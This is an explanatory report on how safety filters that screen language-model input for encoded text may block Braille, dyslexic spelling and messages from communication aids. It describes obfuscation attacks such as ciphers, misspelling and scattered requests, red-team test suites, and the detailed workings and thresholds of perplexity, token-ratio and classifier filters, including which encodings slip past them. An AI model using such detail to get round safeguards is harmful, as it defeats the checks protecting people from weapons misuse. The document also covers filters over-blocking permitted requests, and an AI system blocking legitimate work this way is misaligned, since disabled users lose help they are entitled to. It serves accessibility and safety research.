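# Safety filters for encoded text and their effect on disabled users

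## What do disabled people type, paste or dictate that a filter might find unusual?

Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, often add a safety filter, a second program that inspects the text going into or coming out of the model and can block it. Some of these filters treat ciphers, rare symbols and strange spelling as suspicious, because people have used them to disguise harmful requests and get past a model's defences.

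Disabled people also use rare symbols and unusual spelling for ordinary reasons. A blind student may keep notes in Braille, which is an encoding, a systematic way of writing text in other symbols. Someone with dyslexia may spell a word the way it sounds, and someone who types with their eyes may leave out every word they can. A false positive occurs when a filter marks a harmless message as harmful or suspicious. If the filter then stops the message, that is a block. In a refusal, the message reaches the model, but the model declines to do what the user asked.

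*BrailleBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models handle Braille, gives the same harmless question in print and in two grades of Braille, which shows how widely the written forms can differ. The last row below shows the Grade 2 version converted into dot characters, cell by cell.

| Form | The question |
|---|---|
| Print | Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson? |
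| Grade 1 Braille ASCII | `,who is older1 ,annie ,morton or ,terry ,richardson8` |
| Grade 2 Braille ASCII | `,:o is old}1 ,annie ,morton or ,t}ry ,ri*>dson8` |
| Unicode Braille (Grade 2) | ⠠⠱⠕ ⠊⠎ ⠕⠇⠙⠻⠂ ⠠⠁⠝⠝⠊⠑ ⠠⠍⠕⠗⠞⠕⠝ ⠕⠗ ⠠⠞⠻⠗⠽ ⠠⠗⠊⠡⠜⠙⠎⠕⠝⠦ |

Not counting spaces, the print version contains two characters that are not letters, the Grade 1 version contains seven, and the Grade 2 version contains twelve. The last row contains no Latin letters.

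### Braille as text in a computer

A Braille cell is one Braille character, a grid two dots wide and three high in which each dot is either raised or flat. Six dots give 64 patterns, counting the blank, and some systems add a fourth row for 256. Sixty-four patterns are too few for all the letters, capitals, digits and symbols of print, so Braille uses extra cells as signals. In the Grade 1 row of the table, each comma represents a cell that signals a capital letter, the `1` after "older" represents a printed comma, and the `8` at the end represents a question mark.

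English Braille follows Unified English Braille (UEB), the standard in English-speaking countries since 2016, according to the Braille Authority of North America's *Importance of "No Translation" Option for Braille in Screen Reading Software* (2025). UEB has two grades. Grade 1, or uncontracted Braille, spells every word letter by letter, and learners commonly start with it. Grade 2 replaces frequent words and groups of letters with shorter signs. Zhang and colleagues note that experienced readers and producers of longer texts use it widely. Practised Braille readers are therefore most likely to have text in Grade 2, which looks less like print than Grade 1.

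The Braille Authority of North America gives the example "Can you read this?" in Grade 2 braille. A lone "c" stands for "can" and a lone "y" for "you", while "this" and the "ea" in "read" take one cell each. Without the italics marks around it, the sentence takes eleven characters, compared with eighteen in print. Stored as keyboard characters, it becomes `,c y r1d ?8`, where `?` stands for "this" and `8` for the question mark.

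The meaning of Braille signs also depends on context. Dots 3 and 4 together are the contraction "st" inside a word and a fraction line after a number. Back-translation, which turns Braille into print by published rules, therefore has to take the surrounding signs into account rather than replace each sign with a fixed print symbol.

Computers store Braille in two main ways. Braille ASCII assigns one ordinary keyboard character to each six-dot cell. Unicode, the international standard that gives every character a number, reserves the range U+2800 to U+28FF for Braille, with one position for each of the 256 eight-dot patterns. A program can recognise Unicode Braille from the character numbers alone, but Braille ASCII is harder to spot because it uses the same characters as English prose or computer code. Braille ASCII also varies slightly. The contraction "er" appears as `}` in the question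 above, while the Braille Authority of North America gives `]` for the same cell.

Most Braille ASCII sits in Braille Ready Format (.brf) files, in which a person or a program has already translated the text into braille and laid out the pages. According to Wolfner Talking Book and Braille Library's *Web Braille*, such a file looks like gibberish to a sighted person who opens it in a word processor. Bookshare's *Braille Central* offers most of Bookshare's books as BRF, contracted or uncontracted, and the Braille Authority of North America puts the collection at half a million books. According to the DAISY Consortium's *EBraille Project Update* (2025), the specification for a successor format called eBraille came out in August 2025, and the American Printing House for the Blind was testing a converter for existing BRF files. BRF will probably circulate for years, because the old files will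 still exist.

An LLM splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than reading it character by character, and unusual strings produce unusual pieces. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, give the example of someone partway through typing "yesterday". The fragment "yeste" may split into "y" and "este", and adding one more letter may change the split to "yes" and "ter". Braille is split even less predictably. Zhang and colleagues point out that one Braille ASCII character need not be one token, and that the tokenizers of English-centred models are poorly suited to rare Unicode symbols.

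### When raw Braille reaches a chatbot

When a blind person types in Braille, it leaves the computer as ordinary text by default. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that turns the contents of the screen into speech or into raised pins on a Braille display. Many of these displays also have Braille keys. According to the Braille Authority of North America, when someone types on these keys, the screen reader converts the Braille into ordinary text for the application, then converts that text back into Braille so that the user can check what arrived.

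The makers of individual screen readers also describe converting Braille input to ordinary text. According to NV Access's *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide*, NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, converts uncontracted Braille at once and contracted Braille when the user presses space or enter at the end of a word. JAWS, a commercial screen reader, converts contracted Braille immediately, and Freedom Scientific's *Learn More, Do More, New Features in JAWS* lists the Chrome browser and Google Docs among the places where this works. BRLTTY, a screen reader that began on Linux, also produces ordinary text by default.

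None of these makers discusses chatbots. But a chatbot's message box in a browser is much like any other text field, so the question about Annie Morton, typed in Grade 2 on a Braille display, should arrive there as plain English. A filter that flags Braille therefore shouldn't block blind users every time they type, though it could still cause problems in narrower cases.

Some Braille users turn translation off deliberately. Screen readers offer this option, and the Braille Authority of North America insists that developers keep it. Users need it to read or search a book that is already in Braille, or to take notes in a private shorthand without the software converting it. Some programs also let users enter dot characters directly. BRLTTY has a typing mode for Unicode Braille, and according to the NVDA Project, NVDA users have been able to choose a table for it since version 2017.3. Someone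 who forgot to switch back would send raw Braille to the next text field they used, though the documentation doesn't show how often this happens.

A more ordinary way for Braille to reach a chatbot is in a file. The Orbit Reader 20 is a portable Braille display with a simple editor. According to Orbit Research's *Orbit Reader 20 User Guide* (2026), the device translates nothing in stand-alone mode. It saves whatever the user writes to a memory card as Braille, and the user can then move the file to a computer. Snowflake_tvi, a contributor to a Perkins site for teachers of blind students, writes that sighted teachers need such files in print, but the usual translation programs often show only the first twenty or so words. The article recommends a different program. A teacher in a hurry might instead paste the file into a chatbot and ask what it says, and a blind reader might upload a library's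 BRF file and ask for a summary. Both uses are plausible and require no technical skill.

People who produce or teach Braille often handle it as text. BrailleBlaster, a program for transcribers, can show its output as simulated dots or as ASCII text, and a transcriber checking an odd contraction could copy either. Braille also appears in print documents on the web, such as codebooks and teaching manuals. The Braille Authority's guidance on translation, for example, contains a line of Unicode Braille, so anyone who pastes the full text into a chatbot for a summary sends that line too.

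Mistakes in back-translation, the conversion of braille into print, can also leave strange fragments in a user's text. The Braille Authority of North America's *Summary of Progress and Remaining Challenges in UEB Electronic Braille Translation* (2026) lists current examples. Liblouis, an open-source translation library used by JAWS, NVDA and Android's TalkBack, turns a correctly typed "http://" into "httpcc//". Other errors begin with the typist. In Grade 2 braille, "bl" at the start of a word can be short for "blind", so a writer who wants "Bldg." must first type a sign that marks the letters as literal. Without that sign, software that follows the rules produces "Blinddg." Mathematics typed through VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, mostly fails to convert outside a special calculator that Apple added in 2025.

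Braille settings can also garble text. In *Learning braille table for braille screen input*, a post on the AppleVis forum, Khomus (2026) describes an at sign that seemed to turn into a percent sign and a full stop that the software read as the contraction "dd". The writer had set input to an older American code and output to UEB. The Braille Authority of North America reports that, in JAWS and possibly a few notetakers, some browser input fields accept only computer braille, a code with different signs for common punctuation. A user who typed ordinary Grade 2 into such a field would presumably get the wrong characters.

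Back-translation errors are probably the most common of these cases, because they can occur during everyday typing, without a file or special mode. They are also the hardest for a filter to identify, since nothing in "httpcc//" marks it as Braille. The manuals and guidance contain no figures on how many people type in Braille or how much raw Braille ends up in chatbots, so the frequency of all these cases is unknown.

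### Dyslexic spelling

To build exercises for a spelling game, Rello, Bayarri and colleagues (2014), in *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia*, analysed 2,654 errors from English texts by children with dyslexia and 1,171 from Spanish ones. Some children added letters ("arround") or dropped them ("emty" for "empty"). Some swapped one letter for another ("scholl" for "school") or put the right letters in the wrong order ("littel"). Others split a word in two ("mis understanding"), ran two together ("alot"), or attached the wrong ending ("warnment" for "warning"). A single word can contain several errors, such as "probley" for "probably". Some errors form a different real word, such as "witch" for "which", so a plain spelling checker would not flag them.

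Only some of these misspellings are strictly phonetic. "Emty" follows the sound of the word, but "littel" and "scholl" look more like trouble with which letters to use and in what order. People without dyslexia make the same mistakes, as Rello and colleagues acknowledge. A filter could not tell from the spelling alone whether the writer is disabled, careless, young or trying to disguise a word. The examples also come from children. Adults who use spelling correction may send a chatbot fewer non-words and more real words in the wrong place.

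Rello and colleagues draw on earlier research which found that people with dyslexia often do not consciously notice errors as they read. If a filter blocks their text and asks them to rephrase it or check their spelling, dyslexia makes it harder for them to find what to correct.

Rello and colleagues cite estimates that dyslexia affects 10 to 17.5 percent of the United States population and 8.6 to 11.8 percent of Spanish speakers. These figures are more than a decade old and vary with the definition of dyslexia. If a chatbot's American users resembled the general population, 100,000 to 175,000 of every million would have dyslexia. The estimates don't show how many of these users' messages contain errors, or how many of those errors a filter would detect.

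### Communication aids, switches, eye tracking and dictation

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the aids and methods used by people who cannot rely on speech. *Foundation Models in Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Di Paola, Muraro and colleagues, 2024) lists autism, cerebral palsy, brain injury and aphasia (loss of language, often after a stroke) among the conditions that lead people to use AAC. The aids include picture boards, tablets and speech-generating devices. Some users write with letters, while others choose picture symbols from a set such as Blissymbols or Widgit, where each symbol stands for a word or an idea. People who cannot read may build words from speech sounds.

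Writing can be very slow for people with severe motor impairments. Some select letters by looking at them while a camera tracks their eyes. Others control the whole computer with one switch, which they work by twitching a muscle or puffing air. In Nomon, a system for single-switch users, each letter or word has a small rotating clock beside it, and the user triggers the switch when the right clock reaches noon. One selection can take several clicks. Gaines and Vertanen report that non-speaking AAC users average close to 5 words a minute. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) cites speeds as low as 2 words a minute, compared with more than 150 for speech, and lists fatigue and eye strain among the difficulties.

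At 5 words a minute, the eight-word question about Annie Morton takes about a minute and a half to write. At 2 words a minute it takes four minutes. A fifty-word request would take ten minutes at the higher speed and twenty-five at the lower. People who type this slowly have good reason to drop capitals, punctuation and every word the reader can guess. They also have good reason to leave typing errors uncorrected, since Frisch and colleagues note that corrections can take up most of a user's time. A false positive delays them more than it delays someone who types at normal speed, who can reword a blocked message in seconds.

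Some AAC systems use much heavier abbreviation. In one design that Gaines and Vertanen describe, the user types only the first letter of each word and a language model predicts the full words from the conversation. The sample question would become "wioamotr". A filter could reasonably treat that as unusual, but it would rarely receive it, because the system expands the letters before sending the message. Devices mostly turn picture symbols into words before sending them too, as assistive software usually does with Braille.

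Language models can now suggest whole phrases or sentences to AAC users, and text written that way may look no different from anyone else's. Unusual messages would then come mainly from people who have older equipment, get poor predictions, or prefer to choose their own words.

It is hard to know how AAC users write to chatbots, because practical, ethical and privacy problems make their real text difficult to obtain. Gaines and Vertanen had to build much of their test material from messages written by paid online workers, though they included some text from an AAC user and some from people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech. The claim that AAC messages are short and irregular is therefore based mostly on typing speeds and on how the devices work. Frisch and colleagues do not estimate the number of AAC users, and even with a good estimate we would not know how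 many of them use an LLM.

People who can speak but cannot easily type may use dictation. Speech recognition works less well when speech is slurred, halting or weak, as it can be with cerebral palsy or after a stroke. Since the software generally chooses from words in its vocabulary, its errors tend to be correctly spelled words that make no sense together. A filter that checks for strange characters would pass such a message, but one that checks for incoherent text might not. Neither Di Paola and colleagues nor Frisch and colleagues measured how dictation software transcribes atypical speech, and neither provided a collection of dictation errors comparable to the misspellings that Rello and colleagues analysed.

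## Why do safety filters look for encoded text, and how do they find it?

A safety filter can stop a harmful request only if it recognises one. If an LLM has learned to read a certain cipher from its training text, but the smaller program guarding it has not, the model may answer a harmful request that the filter can't read. Security researchers use the term obfuscation for rewriting a request so that a filter doesn't recognise it but the model still understands it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) suggests that this gap between filter and model can arise because developers train the two on different data. It cites earlier research in which disguised text got past prominent filters in up to 100 percent of attempts.

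The model's own safety training can have the same weakness. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of attacks on LLMs, explains that a model may become more vulnerable the less a request resembles the text used in that training. The techniques it lists include misspelling words, removing vowels and breaking words up with punctuation. A filter that reacted to all of these would also react to some dyslexic spelling and some abbreviated messages from AAC users.

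Attackers who disguise their text usually get worse answers from the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. It answered 74.2 percent correctly when they asked plainly, but only 49 and 32.3 percent under two methods of disguise. A model that can't read an encoding can't follow instructions written in it, so an encoding is dangerous roughly to the extent that the model reads it well. Blind users need the model to read Braille well, and that same ability makes Braille more useful to attackers.

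### Braille on security testers' lists

Companies test for this weakness by sending a model encoded requests and checking its responses, and Braille is a standard part of such tests. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* documents a testing service that runs garak, a security scanner for LLMs. The default test sends about 79,000 requests. Its encodings include Braille, Morse code, Base64 (which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols) and the NATO alphabet, in which "a" becomes "Alfa". NVIDIA places Base64 in the top tier of importance and Braille in the second.

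Microsoft's *Converters*, part of the documentation for a similar toolkit, lists more than sixty programs that rewrite text for a test. One is for Braille and another is for the NATO alphabet. A third keeps only the first letter of each word, so "tell me how to cut down a tree" becomes "t m h t c d a t". One AAC design relies on the same abbreviation, apart from the spaces. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (Daniel and Pal, 2024), a security study, also includes Braille, under the heading of accessibility scripts.

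AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from Moonshot AI, passed 81 of 256 Braille tests on the stricter of two measures. In another AVID report (2026), LFM2-24B-A2B from Liquid AI passed all 256. NVIDIA says the test is meant to make the model repeat an encoded message, so a model fails if it decodes the Braille and its output matches the decoded text. The perfect score could mean that Liquid AI's model declined to decode the messages, or that it can't read Braille.

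A developer could improve their score by blocking Braille before it reached the model. That incentive is plausible, though neither NVIDIA nor AVID describes anyone acting on it. The lists show that professional testers consider Braille worth checking, but not how often real attackers use it.

### Rules about characters and patterns

The simplest detector is a rule about which characters a message may contain. For Unicode Braille, a programmer needs only the character range in the Unicode Consortium's *Braille Patterns* chart. Such a rule needs few resources and makes no mistakes about whether a character is Braille. But it ignores the meaning of the text, so a filter that blocked messages on this basis would block a recipe in Braille as well as a weapons question, and would block a long English document because of one line of Braille.

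Braille ASCII has no character range of its own, so a programmer would need a rule about how characters are arranged. In the Grade 1 version of the question about Annie Morton, every symbol and digit is at the edge of a word, where print punctuation also appears. The Grade 2 version puts symbols between letters, as in `t}ry` for "Terry" and `ri*>dson` for "Richardson". A rule that counted symbols inside words would catch Grade 2 far more often than Grade 1. It would also catch much computer code, so a chatbot that helps programmers could hardly block text on that rule alone. It is not known how many chatbots use either kind of rule.

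### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) )

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. At one in a thousand, it would be 1,000. The lowest possible value is 1, when the model predicts every token with certainty. A perplexity filter blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold, on the theory that very improbable text is likely to be unnatural or manipulated. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the threshold as low as possible without blocking any of the original prompts in its test.

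Zychlinski and Kainan trace the use of perplexity against attacks on LLMs to 2023 work by Jain and colleagues, who tried it on whole prompts and on short stretches of text. It suited attacks of that period that added machine-generated nonsense to a request. Later results are poor. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector over 3,000 records at five thresholds, and the detector flagged none, although 346 were successful attacks in fluent language. Harmless prompts can also score high. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), they scored so high that perplexity came close to picking out the wrong prompts. Zychlinski and Kainan also found that perplexity under three small models did not clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones, even though encoded text ought to be an easier target.

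Developers can still use this method. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding filters to chatbots. The library computes perplexity with gpt2-large, a version of a 2019 model, according to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*. NVIDIA's code reference page, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, explains how each check works. The length check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold, 89.79 in NVIDIA's example. The edge check flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end exceeds another threshold, 1,845.65 in the same example.

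Neither NVIDIA nor any of the studies above reports how these checks treat Braille, but we can work out part of the answer. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a message shorter than 90 characters can't trigger the length check. This means the length check won't flag most very short messages from AAC users. A long passage of Grade 2 Braille ASCII at the start or end of a prompt could plausibly trigger the edge check, because text like `ri*>dson8` is hard to predict for a model trained on print.

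Unicode Braille may behave differently. A computer normally stores each six-dot Braille character as three bytes, and the first two are the same for all 64 patterns. If the tokenizer splits the text into single bytes, the model can soon predict two of every three tokens, and the third has only 64 possible values. Even if the model guessed the third at random, the perplexity would settle near 4, the cube root of 64, which is far too low to trip the edge check. The text would still trip the length check once it passed about 360 characters. These figures assume that the model picks up the repetition quickly, and only a test could confirm them. They show that text can look strange to a person and still have a low perplexity.

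### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan propose a cheaper detector. A chatbot has to cut every prompt into tokens anyway, so a filter can use the result at almost no extra cost:

characters per token = number of characters in the prompt ÷ number of tokens

The method relies on how developers build tokenizers. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay in small pieces. Encoded text consists mostly of rare strings. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or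 2.1 characters per token.

For the main test, they collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and put each through five encodings: binary digits, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits. Together with the originals, this gave about 120,000 texts. The threshold that best separated ordinary from encoded text was 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokenizer, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's. Text below the threshold counts as encoded. Across all five encodings, accuracy was 99.7 to 99.9 percent, and the method worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

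This is strong evidence that the filter can recognise those five encodings among English prompts, but not that it can recognise harm. Most of the encoded texts were ordinary prompts that Zychlinski and Kainan had run through an encoder, so flagging a harmless question in Base64 counted as a success. All the texts the filter was supposed to pass were English prompts in print. We therefore can't infer from the accuracy figure how often the filter would stop someone who writes in Braille.

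Another version of the filter handles prompts that mix plain and encoded text. It moves a small window along the prompt, five tokens wide in the example, and checks the average number of characters per token inside the window rather than across the whole prompt. This would matter to a teacher who pastes Braille into an English message. If 200 characters of English at 4.7 characters per token came before the Grade 2 version of the Annie Morton question, the whole message would average about 3.9 and pass. With the window, the filter would probably flag the message when it reached the Braille.

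### Braille under a characters-per-token filter

Braille was not among the five encodings, so the figures in this part are calculations from the published thresholds rather than measurements.

The Unicode version of the Annie Morton question has 40 Braille cells and seven spaces, or 47 characters. If no token covers more than one cell, the question takes at least 40 tokens, even if every space joins the token after it. The ratio of characters to tokens is then at most 47 ÷ 40, or about 1.18, which is less than half of the lowest threshold, 2.69. To exceed that threshold, a tokenizer would have to fit the question into 17 tokens or fewer, averaging more than two cells each. It could do that only if its training text contained enough Braille for it to merge common groups of cells.

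The real ratio is probably lower still. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains that byte-level tokenizers, including GPT-2's, split a three-byte character into three tokens when their training data contained too little of its script for them to merge the bytes. In *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), a conventional tokenizer used exactly three tokens per character for short words in Ol Chiki and Tifinagh, scripts from India and North Africa. Braille characters are also three bytes long. At three tokens per cell, the question would take 120 tokens and the ratio would be 0.39. Some programs might count each fragment as a character, which would give a ratio of about 1, still well under the threshold.

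The calculation for Braille ASCII assumes instead that each unbroken run of letters, digits or other symbols is one token, and that each space is part of the token that follows it. Real tokenizers differ in how they handle symbols, but they usually split unfamiliar strings into more pieces, so most of the ratios in the table are probably too high. The last two rows use "bakes muffins for her friends every day", a fragment of an arithmetic problem in the Braille test by Zhang and colleagues.

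| Text | Characters | Tokens, by assumption | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie Morton question, print | 47 | 10 | 4.70 |
| Same, Grade 1 Braille ASCII | 52 | 15 | 3.47 |
| Same, Grade 2 Braille ASCII | 47 | 20 | 2.35 |
| Same, Unicode Braille, one token per cell | 47 | 40 | 1.18 |
| Same, Unicode Braille, three tokens per cell | 47 | 120 | 0.39 |
| Muffin fragment, print or Grade 1 Braille ASCII | 39 | 7 | 5.57 |
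| Muffin fragment, Grade 2 Braille ASCII | 25 | 11 | 2.27 |

Grade 1 prose should mostly pass, because it keeps ordinary words. The muffin fragment contains no capitals, digits or punctuation, so its Grade 1 version is identical to print. Because of this overlap, the software Zhang and colleagues used to score answers couldn't always distinguish lower-case English from Grade 1 Braille ASCII. The Annie Morton question, which is full of names with a capital sign in front of each, is closer to failing. Three more splits would bring it to 18 tokens and a ratio of 2.89, just under the threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer, and a tokenizer might well make those splits in lower-case surnames.

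The filter is much more likely to block Grade 2, or contracted, Braille. In Grade 2 the fragment becomes `bakes mu69s = h} frs e "d`, where only "bakes" is still a word. Both Grade 2 examples fall below all four thresholds, even on assumptions that favour them. If the calculation is right, this filter would stop much of what experienced Braille readers write, while letting through much of what beginners write.

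Zychlinski and Kainan found that ordinary Chinese and Arabic also confused their filter, and they added a check to spare such languages. It uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, which developers trained almost entirely on English. The filter turns each token back into text separately, adds up the lengths of the results and compares the total with the length of the prompt:

sum of the lengths of the separately decoded tokens ÷ length of the prompt

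For English, the pieces add up to the original, so the result is exactly 1. A Chinese character may take several tokens, each holding only part of it. Such a token produces at least one stand-in symbol when decoded alone, so the total is longer than the prompt. The paper's example is a three-character Chinese greeting that takes six tokens. When the result is above 1, the filter treats the prompt as text in another script and doesn't flag it.

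Unicode Braille would probably benefit from this exemption. For the Annie Morton question, the result is 127 ÷ 47, or 2.7, if GPT-2's tokenizer uses three tokens per cell, and about 1.9 if it uses two. The exemption would fail only if the tokenizer had a whole token for each cell. Braille ASCII wouldn't benefit because it consists of keyboard characters, so the result is exactly 1 and the ordinary threshold applies.

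A company that adopted the complete method would therefore probably let dot characters through but block Grade 2 text from a BRF file, even though BRF is the more common way to store Braille. A company that left out the exemption would block both. The exemption may also weaken security, because the filter no longer checks whether text in another script is disguised. Zychlinski and Kainan set that problem aside because they lacked evidence that such attacks succeed.

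### Trained classifiers

Many filters are language models trained on examples of text to pass and text to stop. Unlike a character count, a trained classifier can take meaning into account, but how well it works depends heavily on the examples. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence* describes a "gibberish" scanner in LLM Guard, a widely used toolkit. The scanner is a trained model that flags nonsensical text, so it judges form much as a perplexity filter does. It could plausibly flag a Braille file or a dictated message with several transcription errors.

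Better training examples can push a classifier towards judging text by its meaning. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guard model for AI agents, pairs each kind of disguised harmful request with a harmless text that resembles it. For example, it pairs a Base64 attack with a request to decode the words "Hello World", and a request with random characters inserted into its words with a question about the delivery of order A7B3D. Training on pairs like these may help a classifier learn that encoding alone is not harmful. Equivalent pairs in Braille would be easy to produce.

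Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an unusually detailed account of a filter built for commercial use. Anthropic's staff wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, and used it to generate artificial training examples. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The filter targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, one classifier read the user's message and another read the model's answer. Together they cut the success rate of attacks in Anthropic's tests from 86 to 4.4 percent.

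Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could still hide a request by scattering it through harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. Constitutional Classifiers++, the successor to the older design, uses an exchange classifier, which first assesses the user's message alone, then checks the answer alongside the message in small batches as the model writes it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design (about 0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (about 0.009 per thousand).

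Cunningham and colleagues write that a request split into scattered pieces often becomes detectable once the model starts to answer, because the reassembled pieces tend to "resemble ciphers that input classifiers are trained to block". This means Anthropic has trained filters to block ciphers. Cunningham and colleagues don't list the ciphers, so we don't know whether Braille is one of them or how much harmless encoded text the training examples contained. The new design probably keeps the same sensitivity, since they reused the input classifier as the exchange classifier.

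The exchange classifier needed about 50 percent more computation than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues divided the work into two stages. In the final system, every conversation is first screened by a probe, a simple formula that estimates whether the conversation is harmful from numbers inside the protected model. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to produce those numbers anyway. About 5.5 percent of traffic scores high enough to be sent to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides whether to block by combining the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

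This arrangement should help people who write in unusual ways, because a false alarm from the probe leads to a closer look instead of an immediate block. But the benefit may be limited, since Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe and the classifier on the same kind of data, and both could have learned to flag ciphers.

A probe also depends on what the protected model can read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on harmful text in five ciphers. Without adaptation, they scored about 60 percent, where guessing would score 50, which the paper attributes to the underlying model's inability to interpret the ciphers. If the same holds for Braille, a probe can judge the content of a Braille message only if the model reads Braille. A model that doesn't read it gives the probe little information, but is also unlikely to carry out a hidden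 request.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and its developers have to decide how high the score must be before the system blocks a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. In most of their experiments, they set the threshold so that the system would block 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. They call these blocks "refusals", although the filter blocks the conversation, not the model.

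Calibrating classifiers this way sets the overall rate at one in a thousand conversations, but it doesn't determine whose conversations are flagged. When Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Nobody has published a similar comparison for Braille.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally records its decisions without enforcing them. The system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, which Anthropic reports as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent flagged by the first Constitutional Classifiers.

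This comparison somewhat overstates the new design's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also give a rate of 0.073 percent for their own version of the older system, with separate classifiers for messages and answers. Most of the fall from 0.38 percent therefore seems to have come before they introduced the exchange classifier or the two stages. The exchange classifier alone had a rate of 0.038 percent and an earlier two-stage version had 0.036 percent, both slightly lower than the final system. The final system resisted attacks better and used much less computation. Its rate of 0.05 percent is low for users as a whole, but the rate could be far higher among the few who send Braille.

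### What companies tell users

Harmless encoded text can set off Anthropic's filters, as the company's advice to users confirms. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for people whose messages have been blocked, tells them to "avoid cipher-like content", such as Base64 strings, git commit hashes, hexadecimal sequences and "other encoded data". A git commit hash is a string of letters and digits that identifies one version of a program's code. It has nothing to do with weapons, so its form must be at least part of what triggers the filter. The page acknowledges false positives and says that Anthropic is working to reduce them.

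The page doesn't mention Braille. Grade 2 Braille ASCII looks at least as much like a cipher as a commit hash does, so the warning plausibly applies to it too, but that is a guess. The filters have the narrow purpose of stopping help with weapons, so a Braille recipe is less likely to be flagged if the classifier can decode it. The risk is greatest when the classifier can't decode the Braille and must rely on its appearance.

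Anthropic suggests that people who need to include encoded content surround it with an explanation of how and why they are using it. A teacher could easily write in print that a passage comes from a student's Braille notes. This is harder for someone who has written the entire message in Braille, since the explanation would be in Braille too. Anthropic also suggests rephrasing the message, sending feedback or continuing with the older Claude Sonnet 4.

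Anthropic gives slightly different advice to developers who build their own products on the model. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* asks them to consider whether the encoded content is essential, as it is for a Braille translation service. It also recommends having their software automatically retry blocked requests on Sonnet 4 and keeping a record of blocks to look for patterns among the false positives. A developer with Braille users could check this record to see whether the filter was blocking them.

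Anthropic's newer guidance, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, no longer includes the warning about ciphers. It covers Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and describes classifiers that run on every request and cover a wider range of subjects, including offensive cybersecurity, much of biology and some kinds of AI development. Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. The warning about ciphers may be gone because encoded text now causes less trouble, or only because Anthropic organized the page by subject instead of format.

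The newer system's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so an uploaded Braille book in BRF format could trigger a block even if the user typed a plain English question. A block is less disruptive than before because, by default, the chatbot passes the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user that it has switched. Products that use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface don't switch unless the developer sets this up, so a blind person might get an answer in Anthropic's own app but not in another company's.

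According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's filter first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and sends only biology conversations on to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A filter that sorts by topic has no built-in reason to treat encoding as suspicious, which should favour Braille users. But it still has to work out what a Braille message is about, and the description by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't cover what happens when it can't.

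Outsiders are unlikely to fill these gaps by observation. Zhang and colleagues point out that company-hosted models don't show how they split text into tokens or what their moderation systems decide. When a Braille question gets an empty answer, the user can't tell whether a filter blocked it or the model failed to read the Braille.

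## What happens when Braille is sent to current models?

If a chatbot gives no useful reply to a Braille message, a filter may have blocked the message, the model may have refused it, or the model may have failed to understand it. The developer needs to know which of these happened before deciding whether to loosen a filter or teach the model Braille, because each change fixes only one of these problems.

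The most direct evidence comes from BrailleBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026. They weren't looking for safety filters blocking Braille, but some of their results are hard to explain by the models' reading ability alone.

### How BrailleBench works

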